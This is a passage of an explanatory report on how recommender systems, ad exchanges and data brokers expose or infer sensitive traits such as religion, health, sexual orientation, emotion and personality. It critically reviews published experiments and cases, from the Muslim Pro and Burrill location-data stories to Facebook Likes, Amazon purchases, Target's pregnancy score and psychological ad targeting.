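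Brokers argue that location data are not sensitive in themselves, according to Mario Trujillo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. This is a poor argument because, as the table shows, the coordinates become sensitive as soon as someone compares them with a map. Advertising trade groups also say that targeted ads save consumers time and pay for free services, which is a reasonable defence of ads for products such as hiking boots but a weak one for selling a record of someone's visits to an oncologist.

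An anti-abortion campaign provides the clearest link from a clinic visit to an ad. Techdirt's *Wyden* (2024) reported US Senator Ron Wyden's finding that a broker's location data had helped to target visitors to abortion clinics with misinformation. The campaign used data from the broker, Near Intelligence, to show ads to people whose phones had been at Planned Parenthood clinics. The advertiser, not a recommender, chose people by the places they had visited. An ad platform's algorithms would at most have decided which of them saw an ad.

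### A prayer app and a priest

Muslim Pro asks for users' location to show them prayer times and the direction of Mecca. In November 2020, when the app had about 98 million downloads, Joseph Cox reported for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that it also sent this location to X-Mode, a data broker that paid app makers to include its software kit in their apps. X-Mode sold location data to defence contractors and, through them, to the US military.

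Cox recorded the traffic from the app, which included precise coordinates and the name of the wifi network. The test showed only that the data went from the phone to X-Mode. The evidence that X-Mode had military customers came from its own statements, including to Wyden's office. Cox inferred that data from Muslim Pro could reach the military, but nobody showed that the military had received or used any particular user's location. Muslim Pro denied selling personal data to the military and ended its relationship with X-Mode. Apple and Google soon told developers to remove X-Mode's software kit from their apps, and the Federal Trade Commission later restricted what X-Mode could sell.

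The harm was mostly fear and lost trust among Muslims who had used the app to practise their religion. The fear was reasonable, since anyone who knew which app the coordinates came from could guess the user's religion, even if the phone never went near a mosque. No recommender was involved, although kits like X-Mode's also supply location data to advertisers.

A case the following year led to a much more specific harm. In July 2021 Jeffrey Burrill, a priest, resigned as general secretary of the US Catholic bishops' conference. The Catholic news site The Pillar then reported that Grindr, a dating app mainly for gay men, had been used regularly on a phone it linked to Burrill.

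The Pillar had obtained commercial records of app use that contained device identifiers and locations but no names. One phone had repeatedly been at the conference's headquarters and its staff residence. It had also been at Burrill's family lake house and near the homes of relatives. A buyer would identify the owner of the phone on Mill Lane in the same way, but from one address, where The Pillar had several.

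The records showed that a phone had sent signals from Grindr in certain places. The Pillar inferred that Burrill was carrying the phone and drew conclusions about his sex life, partly from visits to gay bars and a bathhouse. Burrill lost a senior post, and the allegations became international news. The harm would have been much the same if the inference had been wrong.

In 2023 The Washington Post linked the case to a group of Catholics in Denver that had spent at least $4 million on data from dating apps. Brokers had obtained the data from ad exchanges, so the records about Burrill's phone probably began as requests to fill an ad space. The exposure came from data that Grindr had released so that advertisers could bid, not from a recommendation. Norway's privacy regulator later fined the company for this practice.

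The Post also reported that the Denver group had shared its findings with bishops privately. A priest who missed a promotion because of such a report might never learn why. Burrill's case shows how advertising data can lead to someone losing their job, but nobody can estimate from the published cases how often this happens.

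## Experiments that predict health, religion and sexual orientation from ordinary behaviour

The records that exposed Jeffrey Burrill came from a gay dating app, so they were revealing even before anyone analysed them. Most of what recommender systems record is more ordinary, such as groceries, liked pages, searches and half-watched videos. Researchers test how much these records reveal about health, religion and sexual orientation by comparing them with what people say about themselves.

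### How the experiments work

Attribute inference means predicting a trait that someone has not disclosed from other data about them. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Volunteers supply a record of their behaviour, such as their purchase history, and the true value of a trait, such as whether they have diabetes.
2. The researchers set some of the volunteers aside, often a fifth of them.
3. They train a model on everyone else, so that it learns which behaviour goes with the trait.
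4. They give the model only the behaviour of the people they set aside, and compare its predictions with the truth.

Without step 2, a model could score well by memorising. If only one volunteer bought a kayak and that person has diabetes, the model may learn to associate kayaks with diabetes, which is useless for predicting anyone else's health.

The weakest part of these experiments is often the data on who actually has the trait. Volunteers misremember, and people who hide a trait from everyone they know will probably hide it from researchers too. Medical researchers can sometimes get more reliable data. *Data Note* describes a long-running British health study that added ten years of supermarket loyalty-card records for 244 of its participants, whose health it had already followed for most of their lives. *Cancer loyalty card study-2 (CLOCS-2)* sets out a plan to compare up to six years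 of purchases by people with ten types of cancer and people without cancer. The researchers hope that a rise in purchases of painkillers or indigestion tablets could serve as an early warning. But loyalty cards record what people buy, not what they consume, as *Shopping Data for Population Health Surveillance* points out, and the tablets may be for someone else.

### Facebook Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel reported the best-known experiment in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). They studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and Likes through an app. A Like was a click in favour of a page, such as one about a band or a product, and at the time anyone could see it by default.

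The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 wherever a person had liked something. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard way of compressing a large table, to reduce each row to 100 numbers. (They used 30 for sexual orientation and drug use, where they had fewer answers.) These lists are close relatives of a recommender's embeddings, because people with similar Likes get similar numbers. Finally, for each yes-or-no trait, a logistic regression learned a weight for each number from people whose trait was known:

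score = a + b₁ × number₁ + b₂ × number₂ + … + b₁₀₀ × number₁₀₀

A higher score means a higher probability of having the trait. A company could do the same with embeddings it already has. If a few thousand users of the invented video service had stated their religion, a regression on their embeddings would put a large weight on the first number and would predict that Dev, whose first number is 0.4, is probably Christian.

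| Trait | Groups compared | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Christians and Muslims | 0.82 |
| Politics | Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Sexual orientation, men | Gay and straight | 0.88 |
| Sexual orientation, women | Gay and straight | 0.75 |
| Use of drugs, alcohol or cigarettes | Users and non-users | 0.65 to 0.73 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC for gay men is high, even though fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages. The model relied instead on many popular pages that were each slightly informative, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives", so a man who avoids gay pages may still be easy to identify. The religion test only compared Christians with Muslims, so it does not show that Likes can separate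 a practising Christian from an atheist.

Other writers often misreport these figures as the share of people the model classified correctly. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, writes that researchers could infer drug use with 65% accuracy and political party with 85% accuracy. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, say the 2013 experiment predicted traits including happiness and parental separation with 85–95% accuracy. But the AUC for parental separation was only 0.60, and the predictions of life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.17 with the volunteers' own answers. Kosinski and colleagues contributed to the confusion by writing that their model "correctly classified" people in a given percentage of cases, although they define AUC correctly as a comparison of two people.

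The difference between accuracy and AUC is large for uncommon traits. Of the volunteers who answered the question about drugs, 79% did not take any. A program that answered "no" for everyone would be right 79% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it could not distinguish people who took drugs from those who did not. An AUC of 0.65 is a weak but real signal, even though an accuracy of 65% would be worse than answering "no" every time.

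### Which traits researchers have tested

*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviewed 327 studies that predicted personal traits from online behaviour. Many of the studies tested several traits.

| Trait | Studies |
|---|---|
| Gender | 241 |
| Age | 157 |
| Political orientation | 33 |
| Location | 32 |
| Occupation | 22 |
| Ethnicity or race | 20 |
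| Family and relationships | 19 |
| Education | 16 |
| Income | 13 |
| Health | 9 |
| Language | 9 |
| Religion | 8 |
| Sexual orientation | 7 |
| Social class | 1 |

Solove cites this review to support the claim that hundreds of studies show how easily others can infer data about a person. The claim is fair for gender and age, although 105 of the gender studies and 63 of the age studies came from a series of workshops where teams competed on the same data. But at most 24 of the 327 studies dealt with health, religion or sexual orientation. Many of those used what people wrote, which recommenders may never see. Four of the eight religion studies and five of the nine health studies used tweets.

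The results are also hard to compare. Hinds and Joinson complain that some researchers report only simple accuracy, without saying how many people with the trait their model missed.

A second problem is that the people who are easiest to study may also be the easiest to predict. The review describes work by Cohen and Ruths, who predicted Twitter users' political orientation with 91% accuracy for US politicians, 84% for users who stated their politics in their profiles and only 68% for users who often mentioned politics without stating a side. Kosinski and colleagues took sexual orientation from a profile field that people had chosen to fill in, so their model may likewise do worse on people who hide their orientation. Those people have the most to lose, and researchers can hardly ever test a model on them because they do not disclose their orientation.

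Staying off a platform does not fully protect people from these inferences either. Two studies in the review, both based on the defunct social network Friendster, showed how to infer the sexual orientation of people without accounts from the data of people who had them.

### Purchases

The strongest recent experiment on shopping data is by Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*. They analysed 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 US customers who had donated their Amazon histories and answered a survey. They deliberately used a simple model, whose only inputs were whether a customer had ever bought anything in each of 1,619 product categories.

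| Trait | All customers | Customers who live alone and share their account with nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Cigarettes | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Alcohol | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Marijuana | 0.63 | 0.59 |

These figures are AUCs. By the same measure, the model predicted gender at about 0.9 and whether a customer was Black at 0.81.

The diabetes result of over 0.8 in the paper's abstract comes from the second column. Looking at that group makes sense because respondents reported whether anyone in their household had diabetes or used these substances, and one person's purchases are weak evidence of a housemate's health. But only 61 of the 898 customers in this group had diabetes, and the researchers tested the model on roughly a fifth of the group, so the 0.82 is based on about a dozen people with diabetes. If mixed households were the whole problem, the marijuana result should have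 improved too, but it got worse. The 0.61 is the safer figure for now, though it probably understates how well a model could predict diabetes in people who shop only for themselves.

The health predictions also relied more on obvious purchases than the predictions of gender and race. A customer who bought a sharps container, a box for used needles, had more than seven times the odds of diabetes of a customer whose other purchases were the same. About one customer in eight reported diabetes in the household, which is odds of one to seven, so buying the box would raise an otherwise average customer's odds to roughly even. The predictions of race relied more on many small clues, such as buying pickles, which pointed towards a customer being White.

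Berke and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, which is reasonable. The diabetes predictions were still improving when the researchers ran out of product categories to add, and Amazon has far more customers and much more detail about what they buy. The researchers say they have no evidence that Amazon infers diabetes from purchases.

### Searches and viewing, read by a language model

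Predicting a trait such as religion used to require training a model on thousands of people whose traits were already known, although the training data could come from a different service. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, a survey of earlier research, mentions a team that predicted religion from search queries with a model trained on Facebook Likes. The need for such data was one of the main obstacles to inference, and language models have removed it. A language model has already learned from its training text that Diwali is a Hindu festival, so it can guess a person's religion without any labelled examples. Researchers still need the true answers to check its guesses, but a company or a stalker could skip that step.

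In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested whether Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model, could infer people's religion from their online activity. They had complete ChatGPT histories, Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories for 212 people in India, along with each person's stated religion. In their prompt, they included an example of the reasoning they wanted, inferring that a person was Hindu from searches for temple timings, vegetarian recipes for fasting and Diwali events.

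| Record | Weighted F1 for religion |
|---|---|
| YouTube searches | 0.83 |
| Google searches | 0.75 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT messages | 0.71 |

For each religion, F1 combines the share of people given that label who belong to the religion with the share of its members the model found. Weighted F1 averages these scores, giving larger religions more weight, and a perfect score is 1.

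These scores may be less impressive than they look, because about 80% of Indians are Hindu. If the 212 participants matched the country, a program that labelled everyone Hindu would score about 0.71. On that assumption, the ChatGPT messages and viewing histories added almost nothing, and only the YouTube searches were clearly informative. This makes sense, since people search for things they want but watch many videos only because YouTube suggested them. The weak result for viewing histories is mildly reassuring, because they are the closest of these records to the data in a video recommender. But Llama interpreted each history alone, whereas a recommender can compare it with millions of others, as in the example of Dev and the churchgoers.

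The researchers removed messages in which users openly described themselves before testing what the rest would reveal, so the ChatGPT result does not mean that people keep their religion out of their chats. Before this filtering, about a third of all messages in the wider study of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan contained personal information. Of those messages, 3.9% concerned physical health, 3.0% religion and only 0.1% sexual orientation. A company that wanted to know users' sexual orientation would therefore nearly always have to infer it.

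*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether traits such as party preference can be predicted from the advertisements people see.

### Why most people with a rare label may not have the trait

Suppose 2% of a platform's million users have an illness. A model flags 90% of the people who have it (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (90% specificity).

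| | Have the illness | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 98,000 | 116,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 882,000 | 884,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 15% of the people the model flags have the illness. It misclassifies 10% of both the ill and the healthy, but there are 49 times as many healthy people, so most of the people it flags are healthy.

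The models in the experiments are less accurate than this invented one. The model that distinguished gay from straight men had an AUC of 0.88. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a model with that AUC that wrongly flags 10% of straight men would correctly flag about 65% of gay men. In Kosinski and colleagues' sample, 4.3% of men were labelled gay, so among 1,000 men from that sample the model would flag about 28 gay men and 96 straight men. A reader who takes 0.88 to mean "88% correct" would probably not expect most of the flagged men to be straight.

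Such a weak signal can still be useful for ranking advertisements. Suppose that 5% of people with the illness would click on an advertisement for a treatment, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. The advertisement would get about 230 clicks if it were shown to 116,000 random users, and about 1,000 if it were shown to the 116,000 flagged users. The advertiser gets more than four times as many clicks even though the label is wrong for most flagged users, and each wasted advertisement costs very little. A recommender can also move the advertisement up a little for users with higher scores, without flagging anyone.

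Wrong predictions harm some people much more than others. A user who is wrongly flagged as ill may see months of advertisements for treatments, which is unpleasant but bearable. The harm is much worse if the label reaches someone who acts on it. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could threaten a person's freedom or life. A false label of "gay" could do so in a country that punishes homosexuality. In *Health Policy and Privacy Challenges Associated With Digital Technology*, experts describe how a location tracker could record a visit to a clinic that offers abortions and wrongly suggest that the visitor had one. A person who discovers such a label may have to disclose the truth to remove it.

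Mistakes can also fall mostly on particular groups. In Zaman and Garimella's larger sample, the model labelled 165 of 360 women as men, often because the women had asked about subjects such as software engineering or finance. If a company used similar guesses to choose job advertisements, women in technical jobs would be among the most likely to see the wrong ones.

### Do companies do this?

These experiments show that the data contain information about a trait, but not that a platform extracts it. Even researchers with real viewing histories have to guess what the platform concludes. In *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025), 14 adults explored what a language model inferred from their YouTube histories. The researchers call the results "hypothetical inference" because they had no access to YouTube's own algorithms.

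There is better evidence that some other kinds of company make such predictions. The data broker Acxiom's files contained predictions about alcohol use and mammograms. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a system, already in use, that infers bank customers' attributes from their purchases. The paper acknowledges that this resembles an attribute-inference attack on the same records. The system's developers left out sexual orientation on ethical grounds, so customers rely on the developers to keep choosing not to infer it.

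The most famous case is Target, which Duhigg (2012) described in the New York Times article *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*. Andrew Pole, a statistician who joined Target in 2002, told Duhigg that marketers had asked for a way to identify pregnant customers, even those who did not want the company to know. New parents change their shopping habits, and Target wanted to reach them before its competitors learned of the birth from public records.

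Pole followed much the same design as the academic experiments. Target ran a baby-shower registry where women had disclosed their due dates, so it had records of both their purchases and their pregnancies. Women on the registry bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and many bought calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Pole used purchases of about 25 such products to calculate a pregnancy score. He applied it to every regular female shopper in Target's database and produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

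This part of the story is fairly well supported because it comes from the named person who built the model. Target told Duhigg that almost all of the statements in a summary of the reporting contained inaccurate information, but refused to say which. The article does not report how often the model was right. The 87% chance of pregnancy it mentions is for a shopper whom a Target employee made up as an illustration.

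The story of the father whose teenage daughter received coupons for baby clothes is weaker evidence. Duhigg attributes it to an employee who took part in the conversation with the father at a store near Minneapolis, and names neither the father nor the daughter. The article does not establish that Pole's model selected her. A purchase of something for a baby, for example, could also have prompted the coupons. Even if the model did select her, one correct guess is little evidence of the accuracy of a list of tens of thousands, and a wrong guess would have made a much less memorable story. Solove retells the incident without mentioning any of these doubts.

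The article's less famous account of how Target disguised its targeting is more useful for understanding recommender systems. Target tested its mailings on a small random sample of the women on Pole's list, and some reacted badly. The company then mixed the baby products with things it knew pregnant women would not buy, placing a lawn mower next to nappies and wineglasses next to infant clothes. A Target executive told Duhigg that pregnant women used the coupons as long as they did not think anyone had spied on them.

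## Experiments that infer emotion and personality from sensors, voices and listening

A company that infers someone's religion or diabetes can usually use the result for years. Emotions can change within minutes, so a recommender needs fresh signals to respond to them. Phones and watches produce such signals all day. Researchers have also used this data to infer personality, which changes slowly and which few people state in a profile.

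### What emotion-aware and personality-aware recommenders look for

*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers on recommenders that take feelings into account. It uses the psychologist Klaus Scherer's distinction between emotions and moods. An emotion is a short, intense response to something specific, such as anger at a parking ticket. A mood, such as gloom that lasts a week, is weaker and longer, and often has no clear cause.

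A felt emotion is what a person experiences, while an expressed emotion is what others can observe, such as a smile, a raised voice or a sad post. The two often differ, as when an unhappy waiter smiles at customers. Sensors can only record expressions, behaviour and bodily changes, so any conclusion about a feeling is an inference.

The systems in the survey typically estimate the user's state, label each item by its emotional character, and then reorder an ordinary list of candidates to put items suited to that state higher. For example, a music service might put quiet songs first after a stressful day.

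The first step could use many signals, all of them ambiguous. A racing pulse may mean fear or exercise. Someone who types slowly, stays at home and scrolls until 3 a.m. may be depressed, or may have an injured wrist and a new baby. *Emotion Detection and Music Recommendation System* (2025) describes a program that classifies the listener's facial expression and automatically plays a song to match. A program could also infer sadness from the listener's voice or playlist.

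Measuring watch time requires no extra sensor. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) used donated TikTok histories to work out how long people had watched most videos, and compared that with each video's length. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) treats watch time as the main driver of TikTok's recommendations, and audits of live feeds test how the feeds respond to signs of distress. A feed that responds to watch time can change with a person's mood without estimating it. If Ana watches breakup videos to the end on Sunday nights, the system can learn to show her more of them then.

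Personality-aware recommenders mostly use the five-factor model, or Big Five, according to *A Survey on Personality-Aware Recommendation Systems* (2021). It describes people by their scores on five traits:

- openness: a preference for new ideas and experiences over familiar ones
- conscientiousness: a tendency to be orderly, dutiful and disciplined
- extraversion: a tendency to seek company and excitement
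- agreeableness: a tendency to be trusting, helpful and modest
- emotional stability: a tendency to stay calm and carefree (psychologists call the opposite neuroticism).

The survey finds these personality scores most useful when a service has little other data about a user, because people with similar personalities may have similar tastes.

### Personality from phone logs

Stachl, Au and colleagues ran the standard experiment on phones, reported in *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (2020). They installed a research app on the Android phones of volunteers in Germany and logged calls, app use, music, location and charging for 30 days. The app recorded the length of text messages but not their content. After exclusions, they had 624 people, about 25 million logged events and each person's answers to a 300-question personality test. They trained a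 model on some volunteers and tested it on the others.

| Trait | Correlation between prediction and test score |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 |
| Openness | 0.29 |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 (no better than chance) |

For emotional stability, the model could predict only two narrower traits, carefreeness (0.22) and self-consciousness (0.32). Its best result was a correlation of 0.40 for sociableness, a part of extraversion. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a correlation of that size means the two measures share 16% of their variation. If the scores follow bell curves, a model with a correlation of 0.37 would correctly pick the more extraverted of two random people about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

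Some clues were easy to understand, such as frequent calls at night as a sign of extraversion, but others were not. People who unplugged their phones with more than 60% charge tended to score higher on love of order, and people who spent less time in sports news apps tended to score higher on openness.

Music data, the part of the log closest to what a music recommender stores, added almost nothing once the model had the other data. Location data added nothing. The result gives little support to the idea that listening reveals personality, but it does not rule it out, because Spotify has years of listening from each user rather than 30 days.

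Stachl and colleagues consider their results conservative, since a company could add message content, more sensors and purchase histories. That is plausible, but their volunteers had an average age of 24 and 91% had finished the most academic type of secondary school. Nobody knows how well the clues would carry over to older people with less academic schooling.

### Why a face is weak evidence of a feeling

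Emotion is harder to test than personality because researchers first have to decide what counts as the right answer. Many systems that read faces assume that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. In the best-known case against this assumption, published in 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that people express the same emotion in different ways, that the same expression can accompany different emotions, and that an expression's meaning depends on culture and context. For example, a person may scowl because of anger, concentration or bright sunlight.

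Later work supports parts of this argument. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021), which Barrett co-wrote, found that even actors posing for photographs do not use one standard facial expression for each emotion. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples of emotions that may have no distinctive facial expression.

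The data are also a problem because, as Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) point out in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, research has traditionally relied on posed faces. They argue that psychologists have confused three questions: which faces people make, how accurately others can tell what someone feels, and how others react to a face regardless of the feeling behind it. A classifier trained on posed anger may learn to recognise pretended anger rather than real anger.

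The main reply is that faces do carry information, but researchers have looked for it too crudely. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed reactions to 2,185 emotional videos by people in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants reported at least 21 distinct kinds of feeling, far more than the six that most studies use. The researchers used the faces of everyone who watched a video to predict, with high accuracy, the average feeling it produced. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) sets out a different theory, in which separate movements of the face reflect separate judgements about a situation, and observers combine these to infer an emotion.

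The two sides disagree less about recommenders than it seems. The 2,185-video experiment also found large differences between individuals, and subtler expressions in Japan. A platform could therefore average thousands of faces to label a video as frightening, but still be unable to tell whether one blank-faced viewer is frightened.

Inferring emotion from voices has had less scrutiny than inferring it from faces. The digital rights group Access Now (2021) argued that many of the criticisms of face-reading apply equally to voices. That seems right, since people may raise their voices because a room is noisy rather than because of an emotion.

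### Mood and depression from phones and watches

Other researchers use a combination of signals, such as movement, sleep and phone use, instead of faces. Participants typically answer short questions on their phones several times a day about how they feel, and the researchers test whether a model can predict the answers from the sensor data. Self-reports are imperfect, but they give researchers something definite to check the predictions against.

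Early results looked impressive. *Mood Prediction of Patients With Mood Disorders by Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which 32 people used their phones for two months. A general model predicted their mood with 66% accuracy, and models tailored to each person reached 93%. Another project reported 72% to 81% accuracy for 12 people with bipolar disorder.

These figures can mislead because people differ in their usual mood. Suppose Ana generally rates her sadness at about 10 out of 100 and Ben rates his at about 60. A program that always predicts 10 for Ana and 60 for Ben will look accurate without using any sensor data. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (2026) notes that two prominent earlier studies did not compare their models with this benchmark, so readers cannot tell how much the sensors contributed.

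*Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (2026) found that phone sensing improved on each person's average only for negative feelings, and that the average accounted for a large share of the accuracy in every model. Adding the kind of place people said they were in, such as home or work, did not help. The paper concludes that sensing can supplement questions about mood but cannot yet replace them. This matters for recommenders because a platform usually has no questionnaire answers from which to learn a user's normal level.

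Testing a model on people outside its training data comes closer to a platform's position. For *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026), researchers trained models on phone and watch data from 195 people with depression and tested them on 50 others. The models beat chance on 12 of 15 questions about feelings, motivation and pleasure. Beating chance is a low bar, but it shows that some of the patterns hold for new people. Accuracy varied between demographic groups.

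Evidence that wearables and phones can detect depression is mixed, even though depression should be easier to detect than a passing mood because it lasts longer. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites studies of wearables that link regular sleep to a lower risk of later depression. It also cites a study that objectively measured smartphone and social media use and found generally small, nonsignificant links with a person's later depression or anxiety. Body measurements may do better than phone habits. *PocketPPD* (2026) mentions an earlier project on depression after childbirth in which models tailored to each woman scored 0.85 on a variant of AUC, using heart rate and activity data from Fitbit wristbands.

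Apple has far more data than any of these teams. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, used 2.5 billion hours of records from about 162,000 Apple Watch wearers who had agreed to take part in research. The records covered 27 measures, including steps, heart rate and walking speed. A model compressed each person's week into one embedding, and the researchers tested how well these embeddings predicted 57 health-related outcomes, including whether someone has smoked, takes a beta-blocker or is pregnant. The model performed well overall, especially on sleep.

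Although this is a health project, an embedding of someone's week has the same form as the embeddings that recommenders already use. A company could feed such an embedding into a recommender with existing methods, if it had permission or was willing to act without permission.

### Does matching an advertisement to personality work?

A weak inference matters more if acting on it changes what people do. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested this with real Facebook advertisements in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). Facebook did not let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers used a database of volunteers' Likes and personality scores to find pages that attracted people at either extreme of a trait. For example, liking "Stargate" pointed to introversion and liking "Making People Laugh" to extraversion.

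In the first two experiments, some people saw an advertisement written for their personality and others saw one written for the opposite personality. The third compared a game company's usual advertisement, which promised "intense action", with a calmer one aimed at the game's mostly introverted audience.

| | Beauty retailer | Crossword app | Puzzle game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Extraversion | Openness | Introversion |
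| People reached | 3,129,993 | 84,176 | 534,250 |
| Clicks per 1,000 people, matched and unmatched | 3.3 and 3.3 | 15.2 and 11.1 | 7.3 and 5.6 |
| Purchases or installs per 100,000 people, matched and unmatched | 15 and 10 | 661 and 507 | 374 and 324 |

Matz and colleagues emphasise the relative gains, which reached about 50% for purchases of beauty products. In absolute terms, this was about five extra purchases per 100,000 women reached. The difference would still matter to advertisers, because each sale cost about £8 with matched advertisements and between £10 and £16 with mismatched ones. But almost everyone ignored both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychological targeting can control people's behaviour at will.

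Eckles and colleagues objected that the comparison was not truly random, because Facebook's algorithm chose who in each audience saw the advertisement and favoured people it predicted would respond. If it showed the lively beauty advertisement mostly to students and the quiet one mostly to older, wealthier women, the two groups might buy at different rates for reasons unrelated to personality.

In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accept that this could threaten such experiments in general, but say it is highly unlikely to explain their own results. They had already found that the effects remained after they controlled for age, which helps, though Facebook has much more information about its users than their age.

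The crossword experiment gives some reason to share Eckles and colleagues' concern. Its effect on installs came almost entirely from people low in openness. Among people high in openness, the matching advertisement did slightly worse. In the low-openness group, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926. These unequal numbers don't prove that the two sets of people differed, but they show that Facebook was not simply splitting the audience in half.

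Facebook's tools for comparing advertisements do not solve the problem. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that the platform's algorithm still decides which users see each advertisement. *The A-B Test Deception* calls this divergent delivery. Matz and colleagues faced another challenge from Sharp and colleagues, who thought the results counted against psychological targeting. Matz and colleagues rejected that challenge in their *Reply to Sharp et al* (2018).

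Later researchers avoided the delivery problem by running surveys, in which they could control which advertisement each person saw. In one experiment from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote individual advertisements for Nike shoes and a weekend in Rome, based on the known personality scores of 297 people. The paper presents the results as further evidence that such personalisation works. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested political advertisements matched to people's openness. The matched advertisements kept their persuasive advantage even when participants had been warned that they were being microtargeted.

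These experiments make it more likely that matching has some effect. But survey participants focus on an advertisement because a researcher asked them to, and they don't spend their own money. The personality scores also came from questionnaires. A platform that had to infer them would make many more mistakes, which would probably shrink the advantage. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica boasted of swaying voters in this way before it closed in 2018, but the company's own marketing is poor evidence that it did.

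### Spotify's patent and Facebook's research on teenagers

In January 2021 Spotify received a patent on a method for choosing music based on microphone audio. According to The Next Web (2021), the patent describes how to infer a user's mood, social setting, age, gender and accent. Access Now asked Spotify to abandon the technology. The company replied in April that it had never implemented the technology in any product and had "no plans to do so". It added that patenting something does not always mean intending to use it.

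Companies patent many ideas that they never build, so the filing is not evidence that the method works or that anyone's phone has run it.

A coalition of more than 180 musicians and human rights organisations then asked Spotify to promise publicly never to use, license or sell the technology. Access Now reported that Spotify did not answer by the May 18 deadline. The lack of a reply is not evidence of deployment either, but having no plans in 2021 is a much weaker commitment than the coalition wanted.

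Facebook carried out an analysis of young users' emotions. On May 1, 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked 23-page presentation of the analysis. Facebook had shared the presentation with one of Australia's four largest banks, according to Business Insider. It covered 6.4 million young people in schools, universities and work, The Conversation reported. According to NZ Herald, Facebook could tell from posts, comments and other activity when users as young as 14 felt "defeated", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure".

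Facebook first apologised and then called the article misleading, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook denies it manipulates vulnerable teens for advertising*. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, the company said it offered no tools to target people by emotional state. It also said that the data were anonymous and aggregated, that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements, and that the research had not gone through its review process.

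Outsiders could not fully check either account because The Australian did not publish the document, as BBC's *Facebook denies targeting insecure users* notes. The two accounts are largely compatible, since Facebook confirmed that it had analysed young people's emotions and shared the results with an advertiser, and denied only that advertisers could select people by mood.

But an advertiser can use such research without selecting anyone. According to the presentation, Monday to Thursday was "about building confidence" and weekends were for "broadcasting achievements". A gym could therefore advertise on Tuesdays, and Facebook's delivery algorithm could then learn which teenagers responded, without any label such as "insecure".

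The analysis also measured expressed emotion, which may differ from what a person feels. A 15-year-old who posts "I'm such a failure" may be in despair or may be annoyed about a minor mistake. The press reports give no figure for how often Facebook's analysis was right about an individual.

### How wrong inferences about emotion cause harm

A wrong inference can be hard to detect because the data it leads to may seem to confirm it. Suppose a music service infers that Ben is sad because he plays slow songs, when he just likes them while reading. It recommends more melancholy songs, Ben keeps reading with them on, and the service counts every play as a success, so nothing in the data reveals the mistake. Even if Ben were slightly sad, a month of such songs might not help.

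People also have no good way to disprove an inferred emotion. Nobody can prove that they were not anxious last Tuesday in the way that a blood test can rule out diabetes. The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, where someone could lose a job or a place on a course because a system misread their face.

These systems may also make more mistakes for some groups than for others. A system tuned to North American faces could classify a Japanese viewer's subtler expressions as boredom, and the accuracy of the phone and watch models for people with depression varied between groups.

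An inference can be worth exploiting even if it is inaccurate. Matz and colleagues warn that advertisers could target online casino ads at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling. A poor model would be good enough for that, as with the advertisements for a medical treatment.

Some of the harm comes from collecting the data, regardless of what emotion the system infers. A microphone used to detect sadness also records arguments, visitors and children. In its *Coalition Letter to Spotify* (2021), Access Now warned that such recordings would attract hackers and government agencies, who could listen to a family's argument even if the software had mislabeled it as cheerful.

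## Attack experiments: what a recommender reveals to outsiders

Platforms, advertisers and brokers hold sensitive data and can study it directly. In an attack experiment, researchers take the role of an outsider without that access, such as a colleague, an ex-partner or a journalist, and test how much that person could learn from the recommender.

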